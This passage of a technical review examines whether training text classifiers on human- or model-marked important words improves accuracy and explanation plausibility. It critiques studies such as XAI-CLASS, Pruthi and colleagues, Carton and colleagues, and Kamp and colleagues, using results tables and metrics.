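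In a second test, they kept only the tokens with the most attention, usually 20% of the text, and trained a new classifier on them. SALOSS raised its F1 from 0.83 to 0.87 on SST and from 0.48 to 0.53 on the tweets, and made almost no difference on the other datasets. A control that replaced the TextRank scores with equal scores for every token reached only 0.82 and 0.43, so on these two datasets it mattered which words had high target scores. When the new classifier received one unbroken stretch of text instead of scattered words, the gains shrank to 0.01, and F1 on MultiRC fell from 0.70 to 0.67. This test shows that the selected words carry information about the label, but not that the original classifier used them.

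The researchers also tried χ² scores, which use label information and usually measure how strongly a word is associated with a class. In early experiments, these did slightly worse than TextRank, even though TextRank does not use labels.

A part-of-speech rule comes closer to what people mark. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) bases its rule on the finding that nouns, verbs and adjectives make up more than 53% of the tokens that annotators marked in two classification datasets. It gives each of these words a weight equal to how often annotators marked it. "Superb" would therefore get the same weight in "not as superb as the trailer promised" as in an enthusiastic review. The paper acknowledges that the weights still depend on human marking, and suggests taking them from a sentiment dictionary instead.

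### A question-answering model

The XAI-CLASS method from Hajialigol and colleagues generates both the class labels and the word labels. It starts with unlabelled texts and the class names, and uses two existing models to do the labelling.

In one example, FLAN-T5, a language model that follows instructions, first chooses a class for the sentence "I really don't like The Green Bay packers". A BERT question-answering model then receives the sentence and the class, and picks out the words that indicate that class, here "really don't like". FLAN-T5 classifies the sentence again with these words as extra input, and BERT picks words for the new answer. This is meant to continue until neither answer changes, but the experiments allowed at most three rounds. Finally, a separate BERT classifier learns to predict both the class and the words.

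The rounds are meant to correct mistakes. FLAN-T5 might first label the sentence positive because it contains "really" and "like", and the word "don't" should correct that. But BERT's choice of words depends on the class it receives. If that class is "positive", BERT might return "like", which would confirm the mistake. The process would then stop because the two models agree. In practice, the feedback did not always help. The best number of rounds was zero for Twitter posts, two for 20Newsgroup, a collection of discussion posts, and one for the other datasets with published settings. Finding the best number also requires some labelled texts, which the method is supposed to do without.

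Hajialigol and colleagues describe the chosen words as the ones responsible for FLAN-T5's label. But the BERT model has no access to FLAN-T5's computation, so its answer can only be a plausible guess about which words produced that label. The final classifier is a third model and may use different words.

That classifier computes its word scores from the last attention head of its last layer:

score of token *i* = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *w*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ

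The classifier turns each score into a probability with a sigmoid. The learned numbers *w*ⱼ and *b*ᵢ belong to positions in the text, not to words. If the marked words in the training texts tend to come early, a high *b*ᵢ for the first few positions will reduce the loss without changing the attention. In a standard BERT classifier, most of these attention weights also have no effect on the label.

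### What the XAI-CLASS results show

Each text in the following datasets has one label, so micro-F1, which pools the predictions for all classes, equals accuracy. "Best rival" is the best other method that used no human labels in training:

| Dataset | XAI-CLASS | Best rival | BERT trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.882 | 0.883 | 0.931 |
| 20Newsgroup | 0.753 | 0.857 | 0.966 |
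| UCINews | 0.840 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

XAI-CLASS ties on one dataset, loses by ten points on another and wins by 2.5 points on the third, UCINews. Chance is unlikely to explain the win, because UCINews has 27,556 test articles. But the gain may come from FLAN-T5 rather than the word task. A BERT classifier trained only on FLAN-T5's class labels would show how much the word task adds, and the published tables don't include one.

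The explanation weight raises the same problem. Hajialigol and colleagues tried *λ* = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, but not *λ* = 0, which would have switched off the word task and left everything else the same. Without that run, readers cannot separate the effect of the word task from the effects of the labels, the training settings and the model.

They also trained a fully supervised variant on film reviews and Twitter posts, two datasets that include human word marks, and tested XAI-CLASS on hospital records from MIMIC-III. The last column gives the approximate standard error of a single score, which shows how much it would typically vary with a different sample of test texts of the same size:

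| Dataset | Test texts | BERT baseline | XAI-CLASS | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 200 | 0.856 | 0.878 | 0.025 |
| Twitter | 2,748 | 0.781 | 0.792 | 0.008 |
| MIMIC-III | 2,252 | 0.256 | 0.292 | 0.009 |

The IMDB gain is about four reviews, which is less than one standard error. Scores on this dataset are also unstable. The variant trained without human labels scored 0.915 on the 200 development reviews and 0.864 on the 200 test reviews, a drop more than twice as large as the gain. The Twitter gain is only slightly larger than its standard error.

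The BERT baseline for IMDB and Twitter also appears to come from another paper, since Hajialigol and colleagues refer to it as the model "reported in" *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) by Atanasova and colleagues. If they took the scores from there, the two classifiers may differ in their training settings as well as in the word task.

The MIMIC-III gain is too large to be explained by chance in which records were in the test set. The classifier had to choose among 369 billing categories, and the baseline was Clinical-BERT, a version of BERT trained on clinical text. The paper lists its settings for the other five datasets but not for this one, and it does not specify whether XAI-CLASS learned from the true categories or from FLAN-T5's predictions. The improvement may be real, but it is hard to attribute to the word task.

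The evidence for better explanations is weaker. Hajialigol and colleagues compared XAI-CLASS with Clinical-BERT on five diagnostic properties and presented the results in a chart without numbers. One of the properties is agreement with human rationales, but they used MIMIC-III, whose billing categories have no word-level marks. IMDB and Twitter have such marks and would have been the obvious choice.

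An example from 20Newsgroup suggests that the marked words don't always match the predicted label. The text advertises a 1972 Chevelle "super sport". XAI-CLASS classified it as a sale and marked "sale", "money" and "sport". The official label is "sports", probably by mistake. Hajialigol and colleagues take the example as a sign that a few words do not dictate the classifier's prediction. But "sport" points to a different class, so marking it as important isn't much help to someone who wants to know why the classifier chose "sale".

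### Words marked by large language models

Large language models can mark words for almost any task, given a suitable prompt. Li and colleagues asked several of them to find the passages in discharge summaries that support each diagnosis code, then compared the answers with passages marked by medical professionals. Token F1, ignoring word position, was 37% for Gemini 2-Flash, 35% for Llama 3.3 and 26% for Gemini 1.5-Pro. The attention of an ordinary medical coding model reached 9%.

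The marks a model generates depend heavily on the prompt, and a few human-marked examples can make them much more human-like, though not equally for every class. When Li and colleagues added examples from five summaries, Gemini 2-Flash's agreement with human marks rose from 32% to 66% for high blood pressure, but only from 37% to 45% for type 2 diabetes.

The researchers then trained classifiers on Gemini's marks in two ways. In the first, they trained the attention of PLM-ICD, a transformer for assigning diagnosis codes, to match the marks. In the second, they treated every marked passage as a named entity whose type is the diagnosis code, so that finding the passage also assigns the code. They used different training data for the two designs, so each needs its own baseline:

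| Design | Classification F1, averaged over codes | Agreement with human marks (token F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Training the attention | 68.2 → 67.9 | 12.2 → 13.2 |
| Finding entities | 61.1 → 53.5 | 12.0 → 27.0 |

The loss may partly explain why training the attention achieved so little. It sets a target of 1 for every marked token, as in Eilertsen and colleagues' hate speech classifier, but the attention weights cannot all reach 1, especially in summaries of about 1,700 tokens.

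The entity model produced much more plausible explanations but was a worse classifier. On whole passages, it agreed with the professionals more than Gemini did, with an F1 of 31% against 23%, although Gemini was better on individual tokens. Li and colleagues suggest that Gemini sometimes misses a passage, while a model trained on many of its answers learns the general pattern and applies it consistently. Training on Gemini's answers doesn't correct mistakes that Gemini makes every time.

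Language models can miss words that a human annotator would mark. *X-MuTeST* gives the example of a Hindi post that translates as "Whoever feels offended, let them comment, dogs are allowed to bark." The human annotator marked the expressions for feeling offended, dogs and barking. GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and a Mistral model marked the word for dogs but missed the other two expressions, which are also very offensive in Hindi. A classifier trained on the models' marks would learn to miss them too. *X-MuTeST* adds Llama's words to the final explanation after training instead of using them as training targets, so some of the words a user sees come from a model that took no part in the classification.

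Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to mark words for two tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews and judging whether sentences are grammatical. Mihaila refined the prompts using 30 human-marked examples for each task, then trained a small network to predict such marks from the attention weights of a BERT classifier. This made the explanations more plausible without changing the classifier or its predictions. On tasks it had not trained on, the network agreed with human marks better than 13 other explanation methods did. Its F1 on sentiment was 0.40, compared with 0.35 for the best of the other methods.

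### Explanations written as sentences

Language models can also write explanations in sentences. Many papers call these explanations rationales too, but training on them requires different methods because they don't mark any words.

In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) gave Tencent's Hunyuan-turbo a text and its correct label and asked for the reasoning that leads to the label. They used the explanations to train Qwen models of different sizes on Chinese tasks such as topic classification. Because Hunyuan-turbo was given the label, its explanations do not record how it would have classified the text on its own.

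The way the two tasks were combined made a large difference. When the models learned labels and explanations in the same batches with one loss averaged over all tokens, accuracy mostly fell. The explanations are much longer, so they dominate the average: with two tokens in the label and 98 in the explanation, the label has only 2% of the weight. Calculating the two losses separately and adding them solved the problem. These are the average scores on five tasks when the trained model gives only the label:

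| Model size (parameters) | Labels only | One averaged loss | Two separate losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 73.4 | 70.5 | 77.0 |
| 7 billion | 88.5 | 87.0 | 88.8 |
| 32 billion | 91.4 | 91.0 | 91.8 |

The separate losses improved the smallest model by 3.6 points and the larger ones by less than half a point. Methods that put the explanation and the label in one sequence did worse than training on labels alone. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, likewise trained Llama 2 to write an explanation before its answer, using explanations from GPT-3.5. Accuracy fell on 11 of 18 tasks, although it rose by more than 40% on the mathematics datasets. Zhu and colleagues kept only explanations that led to the correct answer, so wrong answers in the training data cannot explain the drops in accuracy.

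Another option is to give the classifier the explanation as extra input during training. *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* (2026) describes RAKSHAK, a classifier for toxic messages that receives each training message followed by an explanation from a larger model. After training, it receives only the message, because running the larger model every time would be too slow. The paper acknowledges that the training texts therefore differ from the ones the classifier handles later. If an explanation gives the answer away, the classifier may also learn to rely on a clue it won't have after training.

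Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, gave classifiers explanations both in training and at test time, and told the language models that generated explanations not to reveal the label. On a dataset where the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another, explanations from GPT-4o mini raised the average accuracy of four encoders by 17 to 19 points. Human explanations raised it by about ten points more, but the comparison may favour them because people wrote them to justify the label. On a dataset of health claims, the generated explanations helped more than the human ones. Ordinary classifiers don't receive explanations at test time, so these gains are weak evidence of what an auxiliary task can do.

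### Rewards, or no word labels at all

Training can also combine human marks with generated labels. *UltraBERT-JEV* (Mohapatra, 2026) adds an auxiliary head to an encoder that answers multiple-choice questions about documents. The head predicts which sentences support the answer. Some of its training labels come from people, and a reward function selected the others. The head gave annotator-marked sentences higher ranks than two attribution methods, ContextCite and AT2, did. But those methods estimate which sentences a model's answer depends on, and these may differ from the sentences an annotator considers important.

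Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, use no word labels. Earlier methods of this kind typically train three networks: one selects words, another classifies the text from those words, and a third tries to classify it from the remaining words. If the third network succeeds, the selection has missed useful evidence. Brinner and Zarrieß use a single model for all three roles, which makes training more stable. They report better agreement with human annotations than these earlier methods, even though their model was not trained on any such annotations.

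## Does the extra task make classifiers more accurate?

Word labels have raised accuracy in several experiments, usually by one to six percentage points. In others, they have left it unchanged or sometimes lowered it. The result depends on the number of labelled texts, the encoder, the task and how the word labels are used in training.

### Why word labels could help

A positive or negative label carries at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Marking one word in a 256-word review can carry up to eight more bits, because singling out that word takes eight yes-or-no questions. But much of that information may only reflect the annotator's habits. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi and colleagues expect predicting labels and predicting marked words to help each other only if the two tasks are complementary. If the marks add nothing about the label, accuracy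 should not improve.

In designs with a shared encoder, the word labels affect the classifier through the encoder's parameters. Let *c* be the gradient of the classification loss with respect to those parameters, and *e* the gradient of the explanation loss. A small training step of size *η* changes the classification loss by approximately

−*η* × ( *c* · *c* + *λ* × *c* · *e* )

Without the word task, only the first term remains. Suppose the encoder has two parameters, with *c* = (3, 1) and *λ* = 0.5. If *e* = (2, 1), the bracket is 10 + 3.5 = 13.5, so the step reduces the classification loss by 35% more than it would without the word task. If *e* = (−2, 1), the bracket is 10 − 2.5 = 7.5, so the reduction is 25% smaller than it would be without the word task. The word task therefore speeds up learning when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and slows it down when they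 conflict.

Accuracy on new texts depends more on which patterns the encoder learns than on how fast the training loss falls, since a large encoder can usually fit a few thousand training texts anyway. In Marta Quill's favourable reviews, both the praise and the signature predict the label, but only the praise helps to predict the annotator's marks. The word task therefore trains the encoder to represent praise clearly, and the label head may then use it. With thousands of reviews by other people, the encoder would probably learn to recognise praise from the labels alone, and the marks would add little.

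### Small training sets

Pruthi and colleagues tested this on the film reviews in which Zaidan and colleagues' annotators had highlighted phrases. They trained BERT on the labels alone, then with a word head, and then with its last-layer attention trained to match the highlights. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Training reviews | 600 | 900 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 75.5 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
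| Word head | 75.2 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Trained attention | 81.5 | 83.1 | 84.0 |

Training the attention added 6.0 points with 600 reviews and 2.9 with 1,200. The word head made almost no difference with 600 reviews and added 1.4 points with 1,200. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that the word head needs more examples because it first has to learn a new task, labelling a sequence of words. Attention training involves no new task because it adjusts weights the classifier already uses.

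These gains look less impressive once the annotators' time is counted. Most of Zaidan and colleagues' annotators took about twice as long per review when they also highlighted, so 600 highlighted reviews took about as much time as 1,200 with labels only. Attention training reached 81.5% with the 600 highlighted reviews, practically the same as the 81.1% that ordinary training reached with 1,200 labelled ones. The word head reached only 75.2% with 600 highlighted reviews, so labelling more reviews would have been a much better use of the annotators' time.

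The ordinary BERT classifier was also less accurate than Zaidan and colleagues' much older classifier, which reached 88.5% without highlights, although the older one had 1,600 training reviews. A stronger baseline might have left less room for improvement.

The amount of highlighting affected accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues removed marks at random, with a probability that rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and trained the attention on the remaining marks. Accuracy fell as they removed more marks, with a correlation of −0.72. They did not move marks to other words, so this test can't show whether marks on the wrong words would have helped too.

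They found a similar pattern in question answering, where annotators had linked phrases in the question to phrases in the passage that refer to the same thing. In a question about who voices Mabel on *Gravity Falls*, for example, "mabel" was linked to "Mabel Pines" in the passage. With 500 training examples, F1 was 28.9 without this information, 29.7 with a word head and 31.2 with attention trained on the marked words. It reached 37.3 with a loss that also used the links, by training the attention from each phrase in the question to its match in the passage. This supports the idea that richer marks help more, since the links carry information that a list of marked words loses. With 2,500 examples, the gain from using the links, compared with using no annotations, shrank from 8.4 points to 5.0.

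### Would any words do?

An extra task can change how a network learns even if its targets are meaningless. Researchers can train a classifier to mark randomly chosen words as important, to separate the effect of the right words from the effect of having a second task. Pruthi and colleagues ran this control in a related experiment in which a machine, instead of people, marked the important words.

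They trained a BERT teacher to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then trained student classifiers to reproduce its predictions. For each training review, an attribution method selected the 10% of words that seemed most important to the teacher's prediction, and the students learned to predict these words as an extra task. One control used a random 10% of the words instead. Another, which they call trivial, used the first 10% of the words if the teacher had predicted "positive" and the next 10% if it had predicted "negative".

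The figures below show how often each student agreed with the teacher on new reviews, in percent, after training on 4,000 reviews with a word-prediction task. "Best attribution" is the highest of seven methods. A BiLSTM is an older type of network that processes a text word by word in both directions, here without BERT's pretraining:

| Student | No word task | Random words | Trivial words | Best attribution |
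|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 71.1 | 75.8 | 77.4 | 79.5 |
| BiLSTM with attention | 85.8 | 86.0 | 85.5 | 87.4 |
| BERT-base | 93.6 | 94.1 | 93.4 | 96.0 |
| BERT-large | 93.7 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.4 |

For the plain BiLSTM, random words produced a gain of 4.7 points, more than half the largest gain of 8.4. The trivial words did better than four of the seven attribution methods. Comparing only the first and last columns would therefore greatly overstate how much the choice of words matters. This student's agreement jumped from 71.1% to 85.1% when the number of reviews doubled, so it was probably learning poorly from 4,000 reviews, and almost any change to training might have helped.

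Random words did much less for the other three students, adding between 0.2 and 0.6 points. For BERT-base, they added 0.5 points with 4,000 reviews and subtracted 0.4 with 8,000, while the best attribution added 2.4 and 1.7. The choice of words therefore seems to matter for pretrained encoders. However, the best attribution for BERT-base was the teacher's own attention, and the students were meant to copy the teacher. Words that influenced a model are likely to be especially useful for imitating that model, and human highlights may be less useful for predicting human labels.

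Bad marks do more harm when used to train attention than when used to train a word head. With 1,000 reviews, training attention on random words lowered BERT-base's agreement from 91.5% to 90.6%, and training it on trivial words lowered it to 82.8%. A word head can learn a useless task without much effect on the label, but attention to the wrong words changes what reaches the label head. This direct connection may also explain why attention training was so much more effective than the word head when people made the marks.

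### Larger training sets

Carton and colleagues used much larger datasets. MultiRC has about 32,000 examples, in which the classifier must decide whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct. FEVER has about 76,000 claims to check against Wikipedia extracts. E-SNLI has about 569,000 pairs of short texts, and the classifier must decide whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither.

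Their extractor and predictor are separate BERT models, so the two tasks do not share an encoder. The second and third columns of figures below come from the standard version, which hides the unselected words from the predictor. In the second column, the extractor learned without human marks. In the third, it learned from them, with equal weight on every word:

| Dataset | Ordinary BERT | Extractor without human marks | Extractor with human marks | Best variant |
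|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 67.2 | 67.0 | 71.2 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 88.3 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| E-SNLI | 89.7 | 88.9 | 87.8 | 90.1 |

The plain use of human marks made the system less accurate than ordinary BERT on two of the three datasets. Part of the loss comes from hiding words, which lowered accuracy on all three datasets even without human marks. Comparing the two extractor columns gives a better idea of the marks' own effect. They raised accuracy by 2.4 points on FEVER, lowered it by 1.1 points on E-SNLI and made almost no difference on MultiRC.

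Carton and colleagues' best variants beat ordinary BERT by 3.1 points on MultiRC, 1.3 on FEVER and 0.4 on E-SNLI. Only the first two gains were statistically significant. But each result comes from the best of many variants, 72 each for MultiRC and FEVER and 36 for E-SNLI. If 72 equally good classifiers differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of half a point, the best would typically score about 1.2 points above the average, which is nearly the whole gain on FEVER. The significance test accounts for chance in the selection of test texts, but not for how much accuracy varies when researchers retrain the same classifier. The gain on MultiRC is harder to explain by chance variation between classifiers.

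A regression over all the variants is less vulnerable to this problem because it does not depend on the single best result. Extra weight on marked words had the most positive effect overall, and the effect was statistically significant on MultiRC and FEVER. Tagging words as important or unimportant, instead of hiding the unimportant ones, raised accuracy by 1.2 points on MultiRC and 0.6 on FEVER but lowered it by 1.0 on E-SNLI. Selecting whole sentences helped only on MultiRC.

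The benefit of extra weight fits the results of a test by Carton and colleagues on MultiRC. They removed marked tokens from the human rationales, which lost their advantage once about 40% of those tokens were missing. An extractor that finds less than 60% of the marked tokens should therefore be of little use. The plain extractor found 53% and did no better than ordinary BERT. The most accurate variant found 78%, although more than half of the tokens it selected were unmarked.

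That explanation works less well for the other datasets. On FEVER and E-SNLI, the same test suggested that an extractor would need to find over 90% of the marked tokens. The best variants found 79% and 86%, yet their accuracy was slightly higher than ordinary BERT's. These variants tag words without hiding any, so the predictor can still use a relevant word that the extractor missed.

Some human rationales also misled the classifier. On MultiRC, the classifier got 26% of examples wrong when given only the marked text. It would have gotten about a quarter of those right with the full text. Carton and colleagues tried to avoid this by ignoring a rationale during training whenever the predictor could not get the right label from it. This reduced the best accuracy from 91.5% to 90.6% on FEVER and from 90.1% to 88.8% on E-SNLI, possibly because it left the extractor with fewer examples to learn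 from.

### Results across models and tasks

Most of these results come from one or two models on a few datasets, but in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained the last-layer attention of four models on 14 tasks from six datasets. They ran each combination of model and task three times. The tasks included recognising arguments, hate speech and the sentiment of film reviews. Others were artificial, such as deciding whether a sentence mentions a person, with the name as the rationale.

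BERT and ModernBERT, a newer encoder, let every token attend to the whole text. Pythia and GPT-Neo are small language models in which a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. A gain or loss counts as consistent here if the 95% confidence interval for the change in F1 lies entirely on one side of zero:

| Model | Tasks with an average gain | Of these, consistent gains | Tasks with a consistent loss |
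|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Pythia | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| ModernBERT | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 0 | 1 |

F1 rose on average in 27 of the 56 combinations, and only 10 of those gains were consistent. The researchers warn that the intervals are rough because each combination had three runs. Their loss function may also have limited the gains because, like Eilertsen and colleagues', it sets targets that the attention weights can't always reach.

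The most encouraging result comes from a task in which the classifier decides whether a sentence about a topic such as the minimum wage contains an argument. The rationale is the part of the sentence that makes the argument. An ordinary classifier tends to learn the vocabulary of the training topics, which helps little on new ones. Attention training raised BERT's F1 by only 1% on test sentences from the training topics, but by 14% on test sentences from new topics, from 0.69 to about 0.79. That is close to the 0.81 that ordinary BERT reached on familiar topics.

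After attention training, one model did 14% better on new topics, as one would hope if the marks steer a classifier away from shortcuts. The other three did slightly worse, by 3% to 7% on average, though these losses were not consistent across runs. Ferreira and colleagues also found that training on rationales does not reliably help on out-of-domain texts. The 14% gain comes from one model on one dataset, so developers have little reason to expect it elsewhere.

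ModernBERT gained even more on hate speech, where its F1 rose by 22%, from 0.50 to about 0.61. But BERT reached 0.66 on the same task without any word labels, so the attention training may simply have compensated for a poorly trained model.

The hate speech results also show how much scores can vary by chance. Kamp and colleagues used two versions of the dataset. In one, a word counted as marked if any annotator had marked it, and in the other only if all of them had. An ordinary classifier doesn't use the marks, so its score should be about the same in both versions, but ModernBERT scored 0.499 in the first and 0.547 in the second. The 22% gain would be 11% if it were measured against the higher score.

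Kamp and colleagues conclude from these two versions that marks from any annotator help more than marks on which all annotators agree, but the final scores do not support this. ModernBERT and Pythia both ended slightly higher with the stricter marks, and the other two models scored almost the same with either. The conclusion rests on relative gains over baselines that differ by chance, though it would fit Carton and colleagues' finding that missing words do more harm than extra ones.

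### Marking words or labelling more texts

Annotators could spend the time it takes to mark words on labelling more texts instead, so a fair test should compare these two uses of their time. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with cancer pathology reports in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*. Their classifier, a Clinical Longformer (an encoder for long medical texts), had to identify which of 69 sites in the body the cancer started in. They tested it with and without an additional attention mechanism.

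Their main experiment did not use an auxiliary task. They added each highlighted passage to the training data as a short text of its own, with the same label as the full report. As a control, they added an equal number of new reports instead. Macro F1 is the average F1 over all 69 sites, so rare cancers count as much as common ones:

| Training data | Accuracy, basic model | Macro F1, basic model | Accuracy, with extra attention | Macro F1, with extra attention |
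|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 88.5 | 0.567 | 90.0 | 0.597 |
| The same plus 96,679 rationales | 88.8 | 0.571 | 90.4 | 0.617 |
| The same plus 96,679 new reports | 90.3 | 0.611 | 90.8 | 0.625 |

Adding more reports improved the classifiers more than adding rationales did in every comparison. For the basic model, macro F1 rose by 0.044 with more reports and by 0.004 with rationales. The gap was much smaller for the model with extra attention, which gained 0.028 from more reports and 0.020 from rationales.

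Metzner and colleagues recommend that developers who want accuracy spend their annotation budget on new reports. But their comparison is slightly uneven because it matches the number of items, not the time they took. Marking a phrase in a report that a specialist has just assessed is presumably quicker than assessing another report of nearly 600 words. The researchers accept this point and agree with Zaidan and colleagues that annotators should mark the reasons while they assign the label. The comparison is also uneven because the new reports came from the same general pool as the test reports, whereas the rationales came from reports already in the training set.

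The study tested word prediction only in a preliminary experiment. Adding a head that predicts which words matter to the basic model left accuracy at 88.1% and lowered macro F1 from 0.547 to 0.525. Since accuracy did not change, performance must have dropped mainly on the rarer cancers. A different design, which used the rationales to control a new attention layer, raised macro F1 to 0.573 and accuracy to 89.7%. But the extra attention mechanism from the main experiment did slightly better without using any rationales, so the gain may have come from the added layer.

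Adding a small number of rationales did not help either. When the researchers added between 100 and 1,000 rationales for each of ten common sites, overall scores mostly fell slightly, and scores for individual sites changed erratically. For thyroid cancer, the basic model's F1 was 0 without rationales, 0.23 with 100 and 0.09 with 1,000. These classifiers still had all 87,252 labelled reports, so the result does not contradict the gains that Pruthi and colleagues found with a few hundred film reviews.

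### When to expect a gain

Hase and Bansal (2021) argue in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* that explanations can help only if they let a model infer something it could not infer as well from the text alone. They demonstrated this with an artificial task. Each input was a sequence of integers, and the label depended on whether one integer occurred more often than another. An index number in the sequence determined which integers to compare. The training data had ten sequences for each of 500 index numbers, and each sequence came with an explanation that gave the integers for its index.

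The model looked up explanations from similar training sequences and used them as extra input, rather than learning to predict them. Its accuracy rose from about 61% to over 98%. Training on ten times as many sequences without explanations raised accuracy only to 87%, so here the explanations helped far more than extra data.

The same method produced no significant gain on three real datasets, at any training set size. One of them was TACRED, where a classifier identifies the relation between two people or things in a sentence. With 5,000 training examples, adding explanations gained 0.28 points, which is within the margin of error, while adding another 5,000 examples without explanations gained 1.28. Hase and Bansal suggest that pretrained models may already have, or be able to infer, much of the information that people's explanations would provide. If so, better pretraining should make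 explanations less useful, although Hase and Bansal also expect better models to use explanations more effectively.

The model must also be able to interpret the explanations. In the artificial task, the successful explanations listed two pairs of integers, only one of which mattered for the given sequence. When Hase and Bansal listed only the pair that mattered, which a person would find clearer, accuracy was around 75%. Nothing indicated that the model should count those two integers and ignore the others. An explanation loss avoids some of this difficulty, because the researcher decides in advance how the marks should change the attention or the word scores.

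Learning to produce explanations does not necessarily change how a model does its main task. Hase and Bansal reviewed studies in which models learned to write explanations in sentences alongside their answers, and none found better task performance. The reviewers call this "surprising and possibly concerning".

Marks sometimes carry little new information, as with the pathology reports. When Metzner and colleagues deleted the marked passages before training, the basic model's accuracy was 88.1%, compared with 88.5% for full reports, and the model with extra attention reached 90.0% either way. The rest of the report evidently contained enough clues to the site of the cancer. Macro F1 fell by 0.01 to 0.02, which suggests that the marked passages mattered more for rare cancers, which had fewer training reports.

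Studies have had mixed results in predicting whether a set of rationales is worth using. Carton and colleagues measured how accurate classifiers were when given only the marked text. From this, they predicted a large benefit for MultiRC, a small one for FEVER and an unclear one for E-SNLI, and the gains followed that order. Kamp and colleagues used a related measure on more tasks and models and found that it did not reliably predict where attention training would help.

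Whether explanations help or hurt may depend more on the dataset than on the details of training. Zhu and colleagues trained language models to write explanations before their answers. When they repeated the experiment with several datasets mixed together, explanations helped and hurt on the same datasets as before. For word labels, the safest approach is to test them on the task at hand, with several training runs per version and random words as a control.

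## Do the explanations come to resemble human ones, and what does that cost?

Classifiers trained on the words people marked as important often produce explanations that agree better with those marks, sometimes with no measurable loss of accuracy. The improvement is hard to measure because agreement scores depend heavily on how researchers use attributions to select a set of words.

### Three measures of agreement

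Most of this research uses three measures from DeYoung and colleagues. Suppose an annotator marks "truly superb" in the review "What a truly superb film", and a classifier gives the five words attributions of 0.05, 0.05, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.30. To get a rationale, a researcher has to decide how many of the highest-scoring words to keep:

| Words kept | Rationale | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | Overlap | Overlap F1 |
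|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | superb | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | superb film | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | truly superb film | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1 |

Precision is the share of the kept words that the annotator marked, and recall is the share of the marked words that the rationale keeps. Token F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Overlap F1 counts matching phrases instead of matching words. The overlap between a kept phrase and a marked phrase is the number of words in both divided by the number in either, and the phrases match only if it is more than 0.5. Keeping a third word therefore raises overlap F1 from 0 to 1, even though the classifier and its attributions don't change.

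The third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), needs no cut-off. It adds the words one at a time, starting with the highest score. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, gives the formula, in which *P*ₙ and *R*ₙ are the precision and recall after *n* words:

AUPRC = Σₙ ( *R*ₙ − *R*ₙ₋₁ ) × *P*ₙ

In the example, "superb" raises recall to 0.5 at a precision of 1, "film" adds no recall, and "truly" raises recall to 1 at a precision of 0.67. The AUPRC is 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.83. A random ranking's AUPRC roughly equals the share of words that are marked, so scores are not comparable between datasets with sparse marks and datasets with dense ones.

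### Hate speech: the first results

Mathew and colleagues trained the attention of two networks on the marks in HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. One was BERT and the other a BiRNN, the older kind of network that includes the BiLSTM. To test agreement, they kept the five tokens with the most attention in each post, since annotators had marked about five on average. These are the scores without attention training and then with it:

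| Network | Accuracy | Overlap F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN | 0.621 → 0.629 | 0.167 → 0.222 | 0.369 → 0.506 | 0.643 → 0.841 |
| BERT | 0.690 → 0.698 | 0.130 → 0.120 | 0.497 → 0.411 | 0.778 → 0.626 |

After training on the human marks, the BiRNN's attention resembled them much more closely. BERT became slightly more accurate, but its attention agreed less with the marks. LIME explanations showed the same pattern, with AUPRC rising from 0.650 to 0.685 for the BiRNN and falling from 0.747 to 0.722 for BERT.

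Mathew and colleagues do not explain the drop. They chose the explanation weight, *λ* = 100, to maximize classification performance rather than plausibility. But they found that larger weights improved plausibility, so a smaller weight would presumably not have helped.

Always keeping five tokens also limits the scores. If annotators marked only two tokens in a post, a five-token rationale contains at least three unmarked ones, so its token F1 can't exceed 0.57, even if the classifier ranks the two marked tokens first.

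### Supervised Rational Attention

Eilertsen and colleagues got much higher agreement from BERT with Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), which trains a single attention head in one of the upper layers. They varied the explanation weight from 0 to 100:

| *λ* | Accuracy | Overlap F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.684 | 0.019 | 0.122 |
| 0.05 | 0.679 | 0.397 | 0.540 |
| 1 | 0.689 | 0.503 | 0.619 |
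| 10 | 0.695 | 0.537 | 0.648 |
| 100 | 0.700 | 0.572 | 0.678 |

Even a tiny weight produced most of the improvement. Accuracy stayed between 0.674 and 0.700 for all eleven weights tested, with no sign of a drop. The choice of head to train also made little difference, as each of the twelve heads in the chosen layer reached an overlap F1 between 0.528 and 0.551.

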